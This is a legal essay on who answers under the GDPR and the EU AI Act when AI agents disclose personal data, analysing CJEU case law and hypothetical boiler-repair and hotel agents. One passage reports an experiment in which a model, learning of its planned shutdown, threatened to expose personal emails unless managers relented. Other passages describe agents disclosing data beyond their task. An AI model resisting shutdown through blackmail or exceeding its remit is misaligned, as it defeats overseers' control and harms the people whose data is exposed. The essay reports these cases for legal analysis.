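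The think tank quotes the Article 29 Working Party's phrase "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". The phrase comes from a statement that the Working Party's chair, Falque-Pierrotin (2014), sent to the US State Department in May 2014. The Working Party complained that people were wrongly presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights and principles. It wrote that compliance measures, such as documentation and impact assessments, may vary with risk, but the principles stay the same. However, it also called the principles "inherently scalable" because they contain words like "adequate" and "necessary". The Working Party was discussing a draft of the GDPR, but the EDPB's 2020 guidelines quote the passage with approval.

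Those words give the association little support. What is "necessary" depends on the purpose, not on the effort of compliance. A contractor does not need to know about the surgery, however expensive it is to keep that detail out of an email. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the GDPR's outcome duties "ostensibly absolute" and finds that data protection authorities treat them that way. Its example is the Italian authority's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023, which it attributes to ChatGPT including personal data in its outputs without a legal ground. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October 2026 that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". A defender of proportionate care can agree with this, because the remark does not define good compliance.

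The objection has two good replies. First, the standard is objective, so a controller that tried hard with poor tools has not taken appropriate measures. The EDPB treats cost as a factor in choosing between effective measures, never as a reason to go without them. Second, care does not make every use lawful. The Irish Data Protection Commission stated in December 2026 that training AI models on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR", and it did not suggest that better safeguards would change this. Controllers choose their purposes and legal grounds deliberately, so they need no allowance for accidents in those choices.

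This suggests a compromise, in which the principles bind strictly for what a controller plans and require care for departures from the plan. The EDPB's guidelines offer some support, since they require measures to ensure that the "processing activity foreseen by the controller" does not violate the principles, "independent of cost". But the compromise fails for the chatbot, because the company foresees about 20 wrongful disclosures a day. The company could reply that the same guidelines let controllers demonstrate effectiveness with error rates, which would be odd if only a rate of zero were acceptable. That is a fair point, but the guidelines could let controllers measure errors without permitting those errors.

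The proportionate view is more convincing in a narrower form. The email about the surgery infringes Article 5 however careful the association was, because the contractor did not need the information. The association's care determines whether it also infringed Articles 24, 25 and 32, and should weigh heavily in deciding whether it may keep using the agent. Defenders of the strict view can accept that the email infringes Article 5, but they would still insist that an association expecting more such emails must disconnect the agent. Defenders of proportionate care would first ask how many emails the association expects, how serious they would be and what a clerk would have done.

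## The view that the law assumes a control nobody has

The housing association could only guess how many wrongful disclosures to expect, because three organisations each hold part of the knowledge it would need. The company that trained the language model knows how the model tends to fail but does not know that the complaint files exist. The firm that built the repair-booking product on that model knows which tools the agent can call. The association knows what its files contain. On the mismatch view, the GDPR requires the association to foresee and control things that none of the three could alone.

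### Knowledge and control in different hands

Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five postgraduate researchers argue for this view in detail in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026). They disclose that Microsoft funded the project. Microsoft sells AI agents and the cloud services they run on, so it has a stake in who is held responsible for them, although the paper's main proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

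Regulators normally hold an organisation responsible on the assumption that its staff can predict the risks of their work, put controls in place and explain any failure. AI agents undermine each part of that assumption because they choose how to carry out their tasks, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones.

The supply chain adds to the problem. Reed and colleagues distinguish the developer, who trains the model, the integrator, who adapts it for a purpose, and the user, who deploys it. A supplier may know of a risk and keep it confidential, or may be as unaware of it as the user. Some risks arise only when components are combined. A model that tends to give reasons for its requests is harmless without access to files, and a search tool for case files is harmless if only staff see the results, but the boiler agent combined the two. Contracts could require suppliers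 to pass on some of the missing information, but the user would have to know what to ask for.

On the strict view, whoever chooses a tool is responsible for what it does. Reed and colleagues object that legal responsibility for human agents and machines depends on foreseeability and precautions. That is too general, since English law makes employers liable for many wrongs that staff commit at work, however well the employer supervised them. The objection also does little to help a controller under the GDPR, because they find no basis in Article 5 for a defence that the agent acted autonomously. They do think that guidance and enforcement policy soften the duty in practice to "due diligence", a standard above reasonable care. The mismatch between assumed and actual control is therefore mainly a reason to criticise the law, and the association could not rely on it as a defence today.

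### When governance becomes a formality

Regulators ask organisations to manage risk through governance, by identifying risks, installing safeguards, watching for failures and improving the safeguards in response. The association cannot identify a risk that its suppliers have not told it about. Watching the agent helps only if staff can see what it does and understand why, and they can infer little from one leaked detail about when the agent will leak another. The association could therefore keep a risk register, adopt a policy and hold quarterly reviews without changing how the agent treats the complaint files. Reed and colleagues warn that governance then becomes "a performative exercise".

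Careful monitoring can even increase an organisation's legal exposure. Suppose two associations use the same agent and only one checks the agent's emails. The association that checks finds ten wrongful disclosures, and now has written evidence of them and a duty to act, while the other can say it knew of no problem. The evidence may also count under several laws. If a bank's checks for its financial regulator reveal bias, the same findings may show breaches of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Reed and colleagues conclude that organisations "will naturally prefer ignorance".

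The GDPR does more to counter this incentive to stay ignorant than the paper suggests. An association that checked nothing benefits only until somebody complains, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to prove compliance and the association will have no evidence to show the regulator. The UK regulator also says in its enforcement policy, which the paper quotes, that it will take self-reporting into account.

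### The sources of the argument

The point about missing knowledge comes from *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020), a study of US negligence law. Selbst considers tools that advise people, such as a program that recommends treatments to a doctor. These tools are valuable because they find patterns that people miss, but for the same reason the doctor often cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one. An injured patient who sues for negligence must show that more care would have prevented the harm. If the tool's errors are generally unforeseeable, patients will regularly lose these cases.

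Selbst worries about the victims and objects to professionals shedding their duties "by buying a fancier computer". His argument depends on foreseeability, which Article 5 of the GDPR does not mention, so it applies better to the risk-based duties in Articles 24, 25, 32 and 35.

The point about control comes from *Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025). According to Reed and colleagues, the paper holds that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. On the mismatch view, nobody in the boiler case had both.

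However, Fraser and Suzor think that lawyers can reduce this difficulty by treating an AI hazard as a set of technical and organisational conditions rather than as one aberrant output. In the boiler case, the conditions were the open complaint files, the loose instruction and the lack of anyone to approve outgoing email. The association knew about all of these and could have changed any of them, so it had knowledge and control of the hazard, though not of the sentence about the surgery.

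Writers on US tort law are also divided. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* accepts that some errors are unforeseeable and would base liability on why the failure occurred, which would require developers to track where the parts of their workflows come from. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that accepting a developer's plea that the exact causal path was novel would misallocate responsibility. On that approach, developers need only foresee the type of event, which removes much of the supposed gap in knowledge.

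### Older doubts about data protection law

Critics questioned the reach of data protection law well before AI agents existed. Bert-Jaap Koops argued in *The Trouble with European Data Protection Law* (2014) that the law cannot give people control over their data, and that legislators had stretched it to breaking point by trying to make it comprehensive. In *The Law of Everything* (2018), Nadezhda Purtova warned that the definition of personal data is so broad that almost any information might come to qualify, even weather data. She welcomed this breadth at the time, but predicted that nobody would be able to maintain such intensive duties once they applied to everything. Nearly every step the boiler agent takes involves a name, an address or a message, so the full set of duties applies to harmless steps as well as dangerous ones.

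Another criticism is that the GDPR relies on individual rights that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use, as Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). The tenant can ask for a copy of her data, but she has no particular reason to unless she hears about the email. Edwards and Veale had more hope for duties that do not depend on a complaint, such as impact assessments and certification. These do not burden the tenant, but they rely on the same foresight that Reed and colleagues find lacking.

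### Duties about data and duties about conduct

A capable system can also do harm that data protection rules barely cover, even if its controller complies with every data protection principle. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

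In another of Anthropic's experiments, set in a simulated company, the model read internal emails showing that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the managers cancelled the plan. The GDPR would apply to a real case like this, but the breach of purpose limitation would be only a small part of the wrong done by the blackmail.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies a related gap in product law. An agent that is neither classed as high-risk under the AI Act nor part of a physical product probably doesn't have to meet any general safety requirement before it goes on sale. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply, but it covers cybersecurity, not harm that an agent causes while working normally. This gap is a good reason to have other laws besides the GDPR, but it does not reduce what the GDPR requires of the association.

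### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act (2024) divides duties between providers, who develop AI models or systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them, so it covers some companies that the GDPR misses. It leaves the processing of personal data mainly to the GDPR, and most of its demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Booking boiler repairs is probably not a high-risk use. But under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, so the association's agent might be high-risk if it is a general assistant.

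Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The GDPR imposes no comparable duty on suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify, although deployers must assign competent staff to oversight. A stop button works only if somebody recognises when to press it and the system can return to a safe state. In the boiler case, it could not do so once the email had been sent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites earlier scholarship warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

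The Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. Deployers must monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But the rules on data governance mostly concern datasets that providers assemble before release, whereas an agent collects new data as it works. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between continuous risk assessment and data governance done largely in advance.

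Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A privacy risk counts as systemic only if it stems from the model's advanced capabilities, has a significant impact at EU level and can spread through the value chain. The disclosure of one tenant's surgery would not meet this test, and many similar disclosures by small landlords might not either. Developers therefore have continuing duties but see little of how others use their models, while the organisations closer to that use must do most of their work on data beforehand.

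Much of this is not yet binding. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The GDPR already applies to all of these systems when they handle personal data.

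### Drift in behaviour during use

An agent's behaviour can also change after release without retraining, for instance because it stores notes from one task and reads them during the next. If the boiler agent records that a contractor came sooner when it mentioned a tenant's illness, it may mention illness more often, even though its parameters and instructions have not changed.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification the provider did not plan for requires a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that choosing among documented tools is not such a modification, while learning that updates the model's parameters may be one if the provider had not foreseen and tested it. Gradual drift is the hardest case, because no single event marks the change. The paper recommends keeping dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules so that the provider can tell drift from chance,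 and concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements. In April 2026, before the postponement, the paper treated those requirements as already binding.

A small user cannot rely on counting failures to tell whether a system has become less safe. Suppose the rate of wrongful disclosures rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000, at an association that books 50 repairs a week. Over the next 13 weeks it can expect 0.65 disclosures, and the chance of none is e⁻⁰·⁶⁵, or about 52 per cent. A supplier serving 1,000 such associations would see the expected number rise from 5 a week to 50. This supports the claim that the supplier is better placed to know about the change. But the supplier would need its customers' reports or logs, which contain tenants' data. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*,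 call this a paradox of traceability, because the records needed for accountability can become a form of surveillance.

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires the controller to review its impact assessment when the risk changes, but the controller can do so only if it notices the change.

### The proposed remedies

Reed and colleagues want regulators to extend duties to developers and integrators, following the example of financial regulation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource certain functions to ensure that suppliers disclose important problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow audits. Suppliers have responded by offering contract terms written for the sector. The Treasury can also designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and those suppliers must then test their resilience and report on it. The GDPR has no real equivalent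 for developers. It binds processors, but recital 78 only encourages product makers to take data protection into account. A developer that sells a model and never handles the association's files has no GDPR duties concerning the data in them.

The paper also calls for technical limits set in advance, because policies for reviewing an agent's decisions are not enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that such limits must lie outside the model, because the model may or may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files", but it cannot delete anything through a read-only connection. This remedy is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has control. If the association can block access to the complaint files, it has the control that mattered most in the boiler case. The mismatch view is more convincing about the model itself, since the association cannot change what the model has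 retained or how it tends to write.

Finally, Reed and colleagues want systems to be supervised while they run, probably with AI doing much of the work. This could reveal patterns across many users, including the drift that a single association would miss. It would also require staff whom regulators struggle to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 employees for all its tasks in late 2025, while METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, employs 30.

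The paper suggests judging agents by whether they perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Courts could apply this standard with help from experts in the work concerned. It is close to the proportionate view's comparison with a clerk, and would leave the association with roughly the risk it already accepts from its staff.

### Sharing responsibility

If several organisations have part of the control, the obvious response is to give each part of the responsibility. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, advised policymakers to assign distinct responsibilities to the appropriate actors in each supply chain. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, similarly see the task as making existing, fragmented duties work along the whole chain rather than creating accountability from scratch. Reed and colleagues would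 also share responsibility, keeping the user primarily responsible and adding duties for others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The GDPR already allows some sharing through its rules on joint controllers, which the courts have interpreted broadly.

But sharing liability by fault does not always work. The developer, the integrator and the association may each have made a reasonable choice that combined badly with the others. Nobody is then at fault, and the loss stays with the tenant, who had less knowledge and control than any of them. This is a strong argument for keeping one organisation fully answerable to her and letting it recover its losses from suppliers. It answers only part of the criticism, because holding the association responsible does not give it the information it needed to prevent the email.

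### Where the three views part

All three views can accept that the association is the controller and that software cannot be the controller instead. They differ on the points below. Some of these concern the GDPR's wording, which courts can settle. How much control anyone can achieve is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for retention, output and action.

| Point in dispute | Strict view | Proportionate view | Mismatch view |
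|---|---|---|---|
| What Article 5 demands | The result, whether or not the controller could foresee a failure | Care that matches the risk | A result that no single party can secure |
| Whether foreseeability matters | No, because the controller chose the system | Yes, for types of event | Yes, but only a supplier may know some of the types |
| What proves compliance | Evidence before use that the system will handle data lawfully | Tests, limits, monitoring and records | Evidence of real control, since paperwork may show very little |
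| What should happen if the controller cannot show enough control | It does without the system | It may use the system if the remaining risk is acceptable | Legislators place duties on whoever can exercise the control |
| Who should answer for a failure that no one planned | The controller | The controller, with its care counting in its favour | The controller together with its suppliers |

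## Who answers for an act that nobody chose

The housing association is the controller when its agent books a boiler repair. It is not automatically the controller of everything the agent does along the way, because a controller answers only for processing whose purposes and means it has helped to decide. The email about the surgery at least served the repair. It is harder to decide whether the association is the controller when the agent finds that the tenant owes rent and writes to a debt collection firm.

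Four judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) come closest to these cases. In each, an organisation denied responsibility for processing that somebody else had carried out or triggered, though none of the four involved an AI agent.

### Influence without access to the data

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, June 2018), a German training company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. A data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies, and the company replied that it was not responsible for Facebook's tracking. The CJEU held that the two were joint controllers, even though the company never saw any personal data. The company had made the tracking possible by opening the page, and it could choose the criteria, such as age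 or occupation, by which Facebook compiled the statistics. Merely using a social network does not make someone a controller, and joint controllers do not necessarily bear equal responsibility.

In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, July 2019), the CJEU limited the scope of joint control. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, and every visitor's browser then sent data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked the button or had an account. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data. Neither would have happened without the button, and both helped to publicise the shop's goods. The shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it did not determine the purposes or means of that processing.

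The two judgments applied the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR defines a controller in essentially the same way. The judgments require the controller to be identified separately for each operation. The association might therefore be the controller when the agent searches the tenant's file and sends the email, but not when a supplier later studies the log for its own research.

### An app that the health centre never bought

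The CJEU's *Case C-683/21* (2023) began when Lithuania's health minister instructed the National Public Health Centre in March 2020 to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. Someone claiming to represent the centre told a software company that it had won the work, and the centre's staff emailed the company about the questions its app would ask. The app was in use from early April to late May, and 3,802 people entered their data. The centre never signed a contract, bought the app or authorised its release. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre argued that the company was the sole controller, while the company argued that it was only the centre's processor.

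The CJEU held that an organisation can be a controller without processing any data itself or expressly agreeing to the specific operations, if it actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for its own ends. The centre had commissioned the app to manage the pandemic and had helped to shape its questions, so in principle it qualified, although the Lithuanian court still had to check the facts. Joint controllers do not need a formal agreement. Separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and each has a "tangible impact" on the purposes and means.

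Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the judgment as the first in which the CJEU's Grand Chamber dealt with responsibility for AI tools, even though the term "artificial intelligence" never appears in it. This reading stretches the case, because the app, as far as the judgment describes it, put fixed questions to people and did nothing unexpected. Only the company's release of the app was a surprise. Still, under the ruling, the association cannot escape responsibility for the boiler email merely because nobody there approved it. The association wanted the repair booked, and it chose the files and tools the agent would use to book it.

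The ruling makes an exception if the centre expressly objected before the app's release. In that case, the resulting processing was not on its behalf and the centre was not the controller. An association probably could not use this exception by writing "never disclose health information" into its agent's instructions. In the Lithuanian case, an objection would have shown that another company went ahead on its own account. When the association's own software fails to follow an instruction, no other organisation has gone ahead, so the instruction is only a safeguard.

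### A harmful purpose the operator did not share

The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) gives the facts of *Russmedia*. In August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace, falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. The advertisement included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second found for Russmedia because it had merely hosted the material, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

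The CJEU ruled in December 2025 that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser (*Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press*, 2025). The Court accepted that Russmedia had no influence over what the advertisement said, did not know that it was false and had no part in the advertiser's harmful purpose. But it found that Russmedia had the more general purpose of making advertisements available to the public and exploiting them commercially. Russmedia's terms of use allowed it to copy, alter and pass on whatever users posted. It also accepted anonymous advertisements, which made it easier to publish people's data without their consent.

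The result depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose. Russmedia's purpose was "publishing advertisements for profit", not "defaming this woman". Likewise, the association decided to have repairs arranged by email, but it never decided to tell a contractor about the surgery. If a court described the purpose as "dealing with tenants", that might also cover the debt email.

Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, takes it to mean that a platform becomes a controller by making any one of several choices, such as how long an advertisement runs or which heading it appears under. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, agrees that the Court seems to list these as alternatives, but finds it unclear how many a court would require. She also notes that the Court departed from the opinion of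 its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution because the case involved sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. That is a good reason to read the operator's duties narrowly, but a weaker reason to limit who counts as a controller, since the GDPR's definition does not depend on how sensitive the data are.

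Woods explains that CJEU decisions made after 2020 do not bind UK courts, although judges may take them into account. *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID* are older, so they carry more weight in the UK than the two later judgments.

### One repair and four parties

The table applies these rulings to each of the boiler agent's operations, assuming that a member of the association's staff types the request, the integrator (the firm that built the agent) runs the agent on its own servers, and the developer supplies the language model to the integrator as an online service.

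| Operation | Developer | Integrator | Association | Member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model on data from the web | Controller | No role | No role | No role |
| Searching the tenant's file and emailing the contractor | Processor | Processor | Controller | Acts for the association |
| Sending repairs to contractors that pay the integrator a commission | Processor | Joint controller | Joint controller | Acts for the association |
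| Using tenants' data to train the next model | Controller | Controller for passing on data without instructions | Controller for any transfer it agreed to | No role |
| Looking up a neighbour out of curiosity | Processor | Processor | Controller for storing and securing the file | Controller |

The developer's position is the most contested. Its training choices affect how the agent writes, but to be a controller under the CJEU's test it must also influence the processing for its own purposes, and it has no interest in one tenant's boiler. The ICO accepts that the developer might have no role in the processing if it had sold the association a copy of the model to run itself. If the developer runs the model on others' instructions, it is a processor, but it becomes a controller once it uses the data to train a later model.

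The ICO considers joint control a more accurate description of many arrangements that companies present as controller and processor, because developers' decisions partly fix in advance how deployers can process data. It advises a deployer that lacks control over some of the processing either to get the information it needs or to identify who does have control. Bristows observes that authorities and courts tend to choose the party best placed to protect people, often the developer, and that finding everyone jointly responsible avoids "having to actually answer the question". Joint responsibility has practical appeal, but it is hard to reconcile with *Fashion ID*, because a developer that is paid the same whatever the email says has no evident purpose of its own in sending it.

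The integrator decides which tools the agent has, how much it can read by default and how long it keeps its notes. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* treats influence over such parameters as the decisive factor in *Russmedia*. The Court also relied on Russmedia's own commercial purposes, beyond the service it provided to advertisers. If influence alone were enough, the integrator would be a joint controller of every email its product sends. An integrator that only charges a subscription does not have that kind of purpose, but one that takes a commission and sets the agent to favour certain contractors does, at least for the choice of contractor and the data that the agent sends them. Under *Fashion ID*, the integrator would not answer for what those contractors later did with the data.

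The member of staff who types "book a repair" acts under the association's authority and is not a controller. She becomes one if she uses the agent for private ends, because she then decides the purpose. Suppose instead that the tenant has her own agent, which mentions a neighbour's illness while arranging a shared delivery. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so the tenant may have no duties under it. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such activity, but the company running the agent may say that it is only a processor. There would then be a processor but no controller, and Articles 28 and 29 would do little to help the neighbour because they assume that a controller has given instructions.

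Bristows also asks who the controller is if one agent assigns the task to another. The question is much easier to answer if the exchange is divided into operations. If the contractor's scheduling agent asks why a repair is urgent and the association's agent mentions the surgery, the association discloses the data and the contractor collects them. Each is a controller for its own part, provided that somebody can reconstruct the exchange. Jenkins and colleagues warn that another company may hold the logs, and that liability cannot be assessed from traces that do not show who controlled part of a workflow.

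### When the agent takes up a new purpose

The debt email had nothing to do with the boiler. Either the association was the controller for the debt collection because it left the agent free to act on what it found, or the debt collection had no controller.

*Fashion ID* gives the second answer some support, because it frees a party from responsibility for operations whose purposes and means it did not determine. But in that case Facebook had determined them. All four judgments left the person concerned with at least one controller, and the CJEU says it defines "controller" broadly to protect people's rights effectively. Leaving the tenant with no controller would defeat that aim.

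The principle of purpose limitation supports the same conclusion, since it presupposes that someone can depart from the original purpose and still be the controller. This is not conclusive, because the drafters may have had only deliberate departures in mind. In the debt case, though, the association also has its own interest in tenants paying their rent. Together with *Russmedia*, that interest makes it likely that a court would attribute the email to the association.

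The association's responsibility is less certain if the agent sends the tenant's name to a cancer charity that offers home visits. The association never had that aim and gains nothing from the email, so its only link to it is that it supplied the means. It is still the controller for storing her file, however, and must protect the file against unauthorised disclosure. The tenant could complain that its security was inadequate.

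The two routes lead to different standards. If the charity email is the association's own processing, the unqualified principles of purpose limitation and minimisation apply to it. If the association only failed to secure the file, the question is whether its security was appropriate, which was also the question for Bulgaria's revenue agency after the intrusion. Under the second route, an operator would therefore face a more lenient standard the further its agent strayed from what the operator wanted. This is a strong reason for courts to prefer the first route, although none of the four judgments requires them to.

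### Processors and employees who exceed instructions

The GDPR already has a rule for helpers who go too far. Suppose that the association hired a call centre to book repairs, and the call centre decided to report rent arrears to a debt collector. Article 28(10) would then treat the call centre as the controller for those reports. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU named three situations in which the original controller no longer answers for its processor:

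- The processor has used the data for its own purposes.
- It has processed them in a way incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller set.
- It has processed them in such a way that one cannot reasonably consider the controller to have consented.

The debt email seems to fit the second and third descriptions, but the rule transfers responsibility as well as removing it. When the call centre becomes the controller, the tenant can complain about it, demand her data from it and sue it. An AI agent cannot take on that responsibility because it is not a legal person. The association might argue that it should be no worse off for having used software, but if the rule relieved it of responsibility here, nobody would be responsible.

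The association could reply that the third situation concerns fairness to the controller, which should not have to answer for something it never agreed to, even when there is no replacement controller. This argument has some force, but the CJEU read the three situations together with Article 28(10), which makes the processor count as the controller in those situations, and it did not consider a case where that was impossible.

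An employee is a closer comparison. Article 29 requires staff to follow instructions, but the GDPR has no equivalent of Article 28(10) for them. If a clerk copies tenants' details to start her own business, she decides on a new purpose and fits the definition of a controller. If she instead tells the contractor about the surgery because she thinks it will speed up the repair, she has done her job badly, but the disclosure remains the association's processing. The boiler agent is more like the clerk in the second case, since it has no business of its own to pursue, so on this comparison the association still answers for what the agent discloses.

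The rule on processors can still matter when another company runs the agent. Suppose the association's contract allows the integrator's agent to use only addresses and repair histories, but the agent opens the rent records anyway. On a literal reading, the second situation applies, because the integrator has processed data in a way incompatible with the agreed arrangements. But Article 28(10) covers a processor that infringes the GDPR by "determining the purposes and means", and neither the integrator nor the association chose to look at the rent records. A court would have to decide whether running the agent is enough to count as determining the purposes and means.

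If it is, detailed instructions protect the association and vague ones do not, because nobody can depart from a framework that hardly exists. That partly answers the worry that companies could reduce their duties by telling their agents less. However, the ICO gives the example of a consultancy that could be a joint controller because it receives only high-level instructions and uses a lot of its own judgement. Even then, the client remains a controller too. Where the association runs the agent itself, there is no other company to share the responsibility, however vague the instructions.

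### Whose act it was and whether it was allowed

Attributing an email to the association gives the tenant someone to hold to account, but it does not show that anyone authorised the email or that it was unlawful. Suppose the agent, unprompted, tells the contractor that the tenant's doorbell is broken. Nobody authorised that disclosure, but it is still attributed to the association, and it may well be lawful, since the contractor needs to get in. If a manager had told the agent to mention illness in every request, the association would have authorised the disclosures, but they would probably be unlawful.

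*Russmedia* also separates these questions. FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, lists the operator's duties as a controller. Before publication, the operator must use "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and to verify whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another exception. The operator must also take appropriate security measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. Woods does not regard this last duty as strict liability.

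Defenders of the strict view can cite the duty to refuse, which would keep an advertisement offline unless its lawfulness was proven. Defenders of proportionate care can cite the word "appropriate" and the fact that the Court derived the pre-publication duties from the accountability principle together with the articles on appropriate measures. The Court did not state whether an operator infringes Article 5 when an unlawful advertisement gets past a good filter, which is the point the two views dispute.

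The Court reasoned from the type of event and did not require Russmedia to have foreseen this particular advertisement. It considered an infringement very likely when a site accepts anonymous advertisements and the advertiser is not the person described. An association that lets an agent read health information and send email unsupervised creates a comparable risk, though the likelihood of a disclosure would depend on the agent. The nearest equivalent to the check required of Russmedia would be software that holds any outgoing email containing health information until a staff member confirms that the recipient needs it. If this check missed an email, the disclosure would still be the association's, but the check would be evidence of appropriate measures and could bear on whether the association was at fault, which matters for fines.

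## Whether orders, fines and damages depend on foreseeability

A data protection authority can order a controller that infringes the GDPR to change or stop its processing, and can also fine it. The people affected can claim damages. Whether the controller could foresee what its system would do probably makes no difference to an order, but often determines whether the authority can impose a fine. Being unable to foresee it gives the controller only a narrow defence against damages.

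### A hotel and a guest's medical note

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to handle booking changes by email. An employee asks it to move a guest's stay by a week. The guest's airport transfer has to move too, and the transfer company charges for changes. The agent finds a medical note that the guest once sent to explain a cancelled visit, and forwards it to the transfer company with a request to waive the fee. The hotel is the controller, because the agent forwarded the note while carrying out a task the hotel had set.

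The result may depend on what the hotel did beforehand, so the case has three versions:

- **The untested agent.** The hotel connected the agent to its whole mailbox and never tested it.
- **The careful hotel.** The hotel ran the agent on 3,000 realistic test bookings without a wrongful disclosure. It limited the agent to correspondence with the guest concerned and installed a filter for medical documents, which missed this note because the guest had sent a blurred photograph of it.
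- **The ignored warning.** The hotel took the same precautions, but six weeks earlier the developer had published a warning that the agent sometimes forwards photographed documents to support a request. The hotel did nothing about it.

### Findings of infringement and orders

Apart from fining a controller, an authority can use Article 58(2) to warn it that planned processing is likely to infringe the GDPR, reprimand it for processing that has done so, order it to bring its processing into compliance, or restrict or ban the processing. These provisions refer only to whether the processing infringes the regulation, whereas Article 83, on fines, mentions intention and negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU relied on that wording to hold that fines require fault. The other powers therefore seem not to require it, but this is an inference, because nobody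 had asked the court about orders.

The purpose of an order supports the same inference, because an order protects future guests. If an authority had to prove negligence first, it could not stop an agent from forwarding more medical notes when nobody was to blame for the first one. The argument is weaker for reprimands, which express disapproval of past conduct. A hotel that had taken care could argue that a reprimand presupposes fault, although Article 58(2)(b) requires only that the processing infringed the GDPR.

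The hotel's care still affects what the authority may order. Under recital 129, each measure must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and must avoid superfluous costs. If the hotel had not tested the agent, the authority could reasonably suspend it until the hotel had done so. If the hotel had been careful, an order to stop the agent from forwarding attachments might be enough.

All of this assumes that forwarding the note was an infringement. The transfer company did not need the note, and the guest had sent it for another purpose. The note also contained health data. According to datenrecht.ch's summary of the CJEU's December 2023 ruling in C-667/21, processing health data is lawful only if it meets an exception in Article 9 and has a legal ground under Article 6. The hotel had neither for sending the note to a transfer company, and testing could not have provided them.

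*MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, January 2024) casts some doubt on this conclusion. A customer at a German shop had signed papers that contained his address, income and bank details. Another customer jumped the queue, and staff mistakenly gave him the first customer's appliance and papers. The shop recovered both within half an hour. A local court asked whether the mistake was enough to establish an infringement, and whether it counted as unlawful processing. The CJEU answered a narrower question, holding that such a mistake may indicate that security measures were inadequate but does not prove it, and that a court must also consider the controller's evidence about its measures.

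Defenders of proportionate care can take this to mean that there is no infringement unless the measures were inadequate. The judgment gives them some support, since under it the mistake alone cannot establish "an infringement of an obligation laid down in that regulation". But the case was about the security principle, which contains the word "appropriate". The facts also differ, because the shop's staff gave papers to the wrong person by accident, whereas the agent sent the note to the company it was dealing with, as a reason for waiving a fee. The agent used health data for a new purpose, so the rules on purpose and legal grounds apply directly. The better view is that the forwarding was an infringement in all three versions, but *MediaMarktSaturn* does not settle the point.

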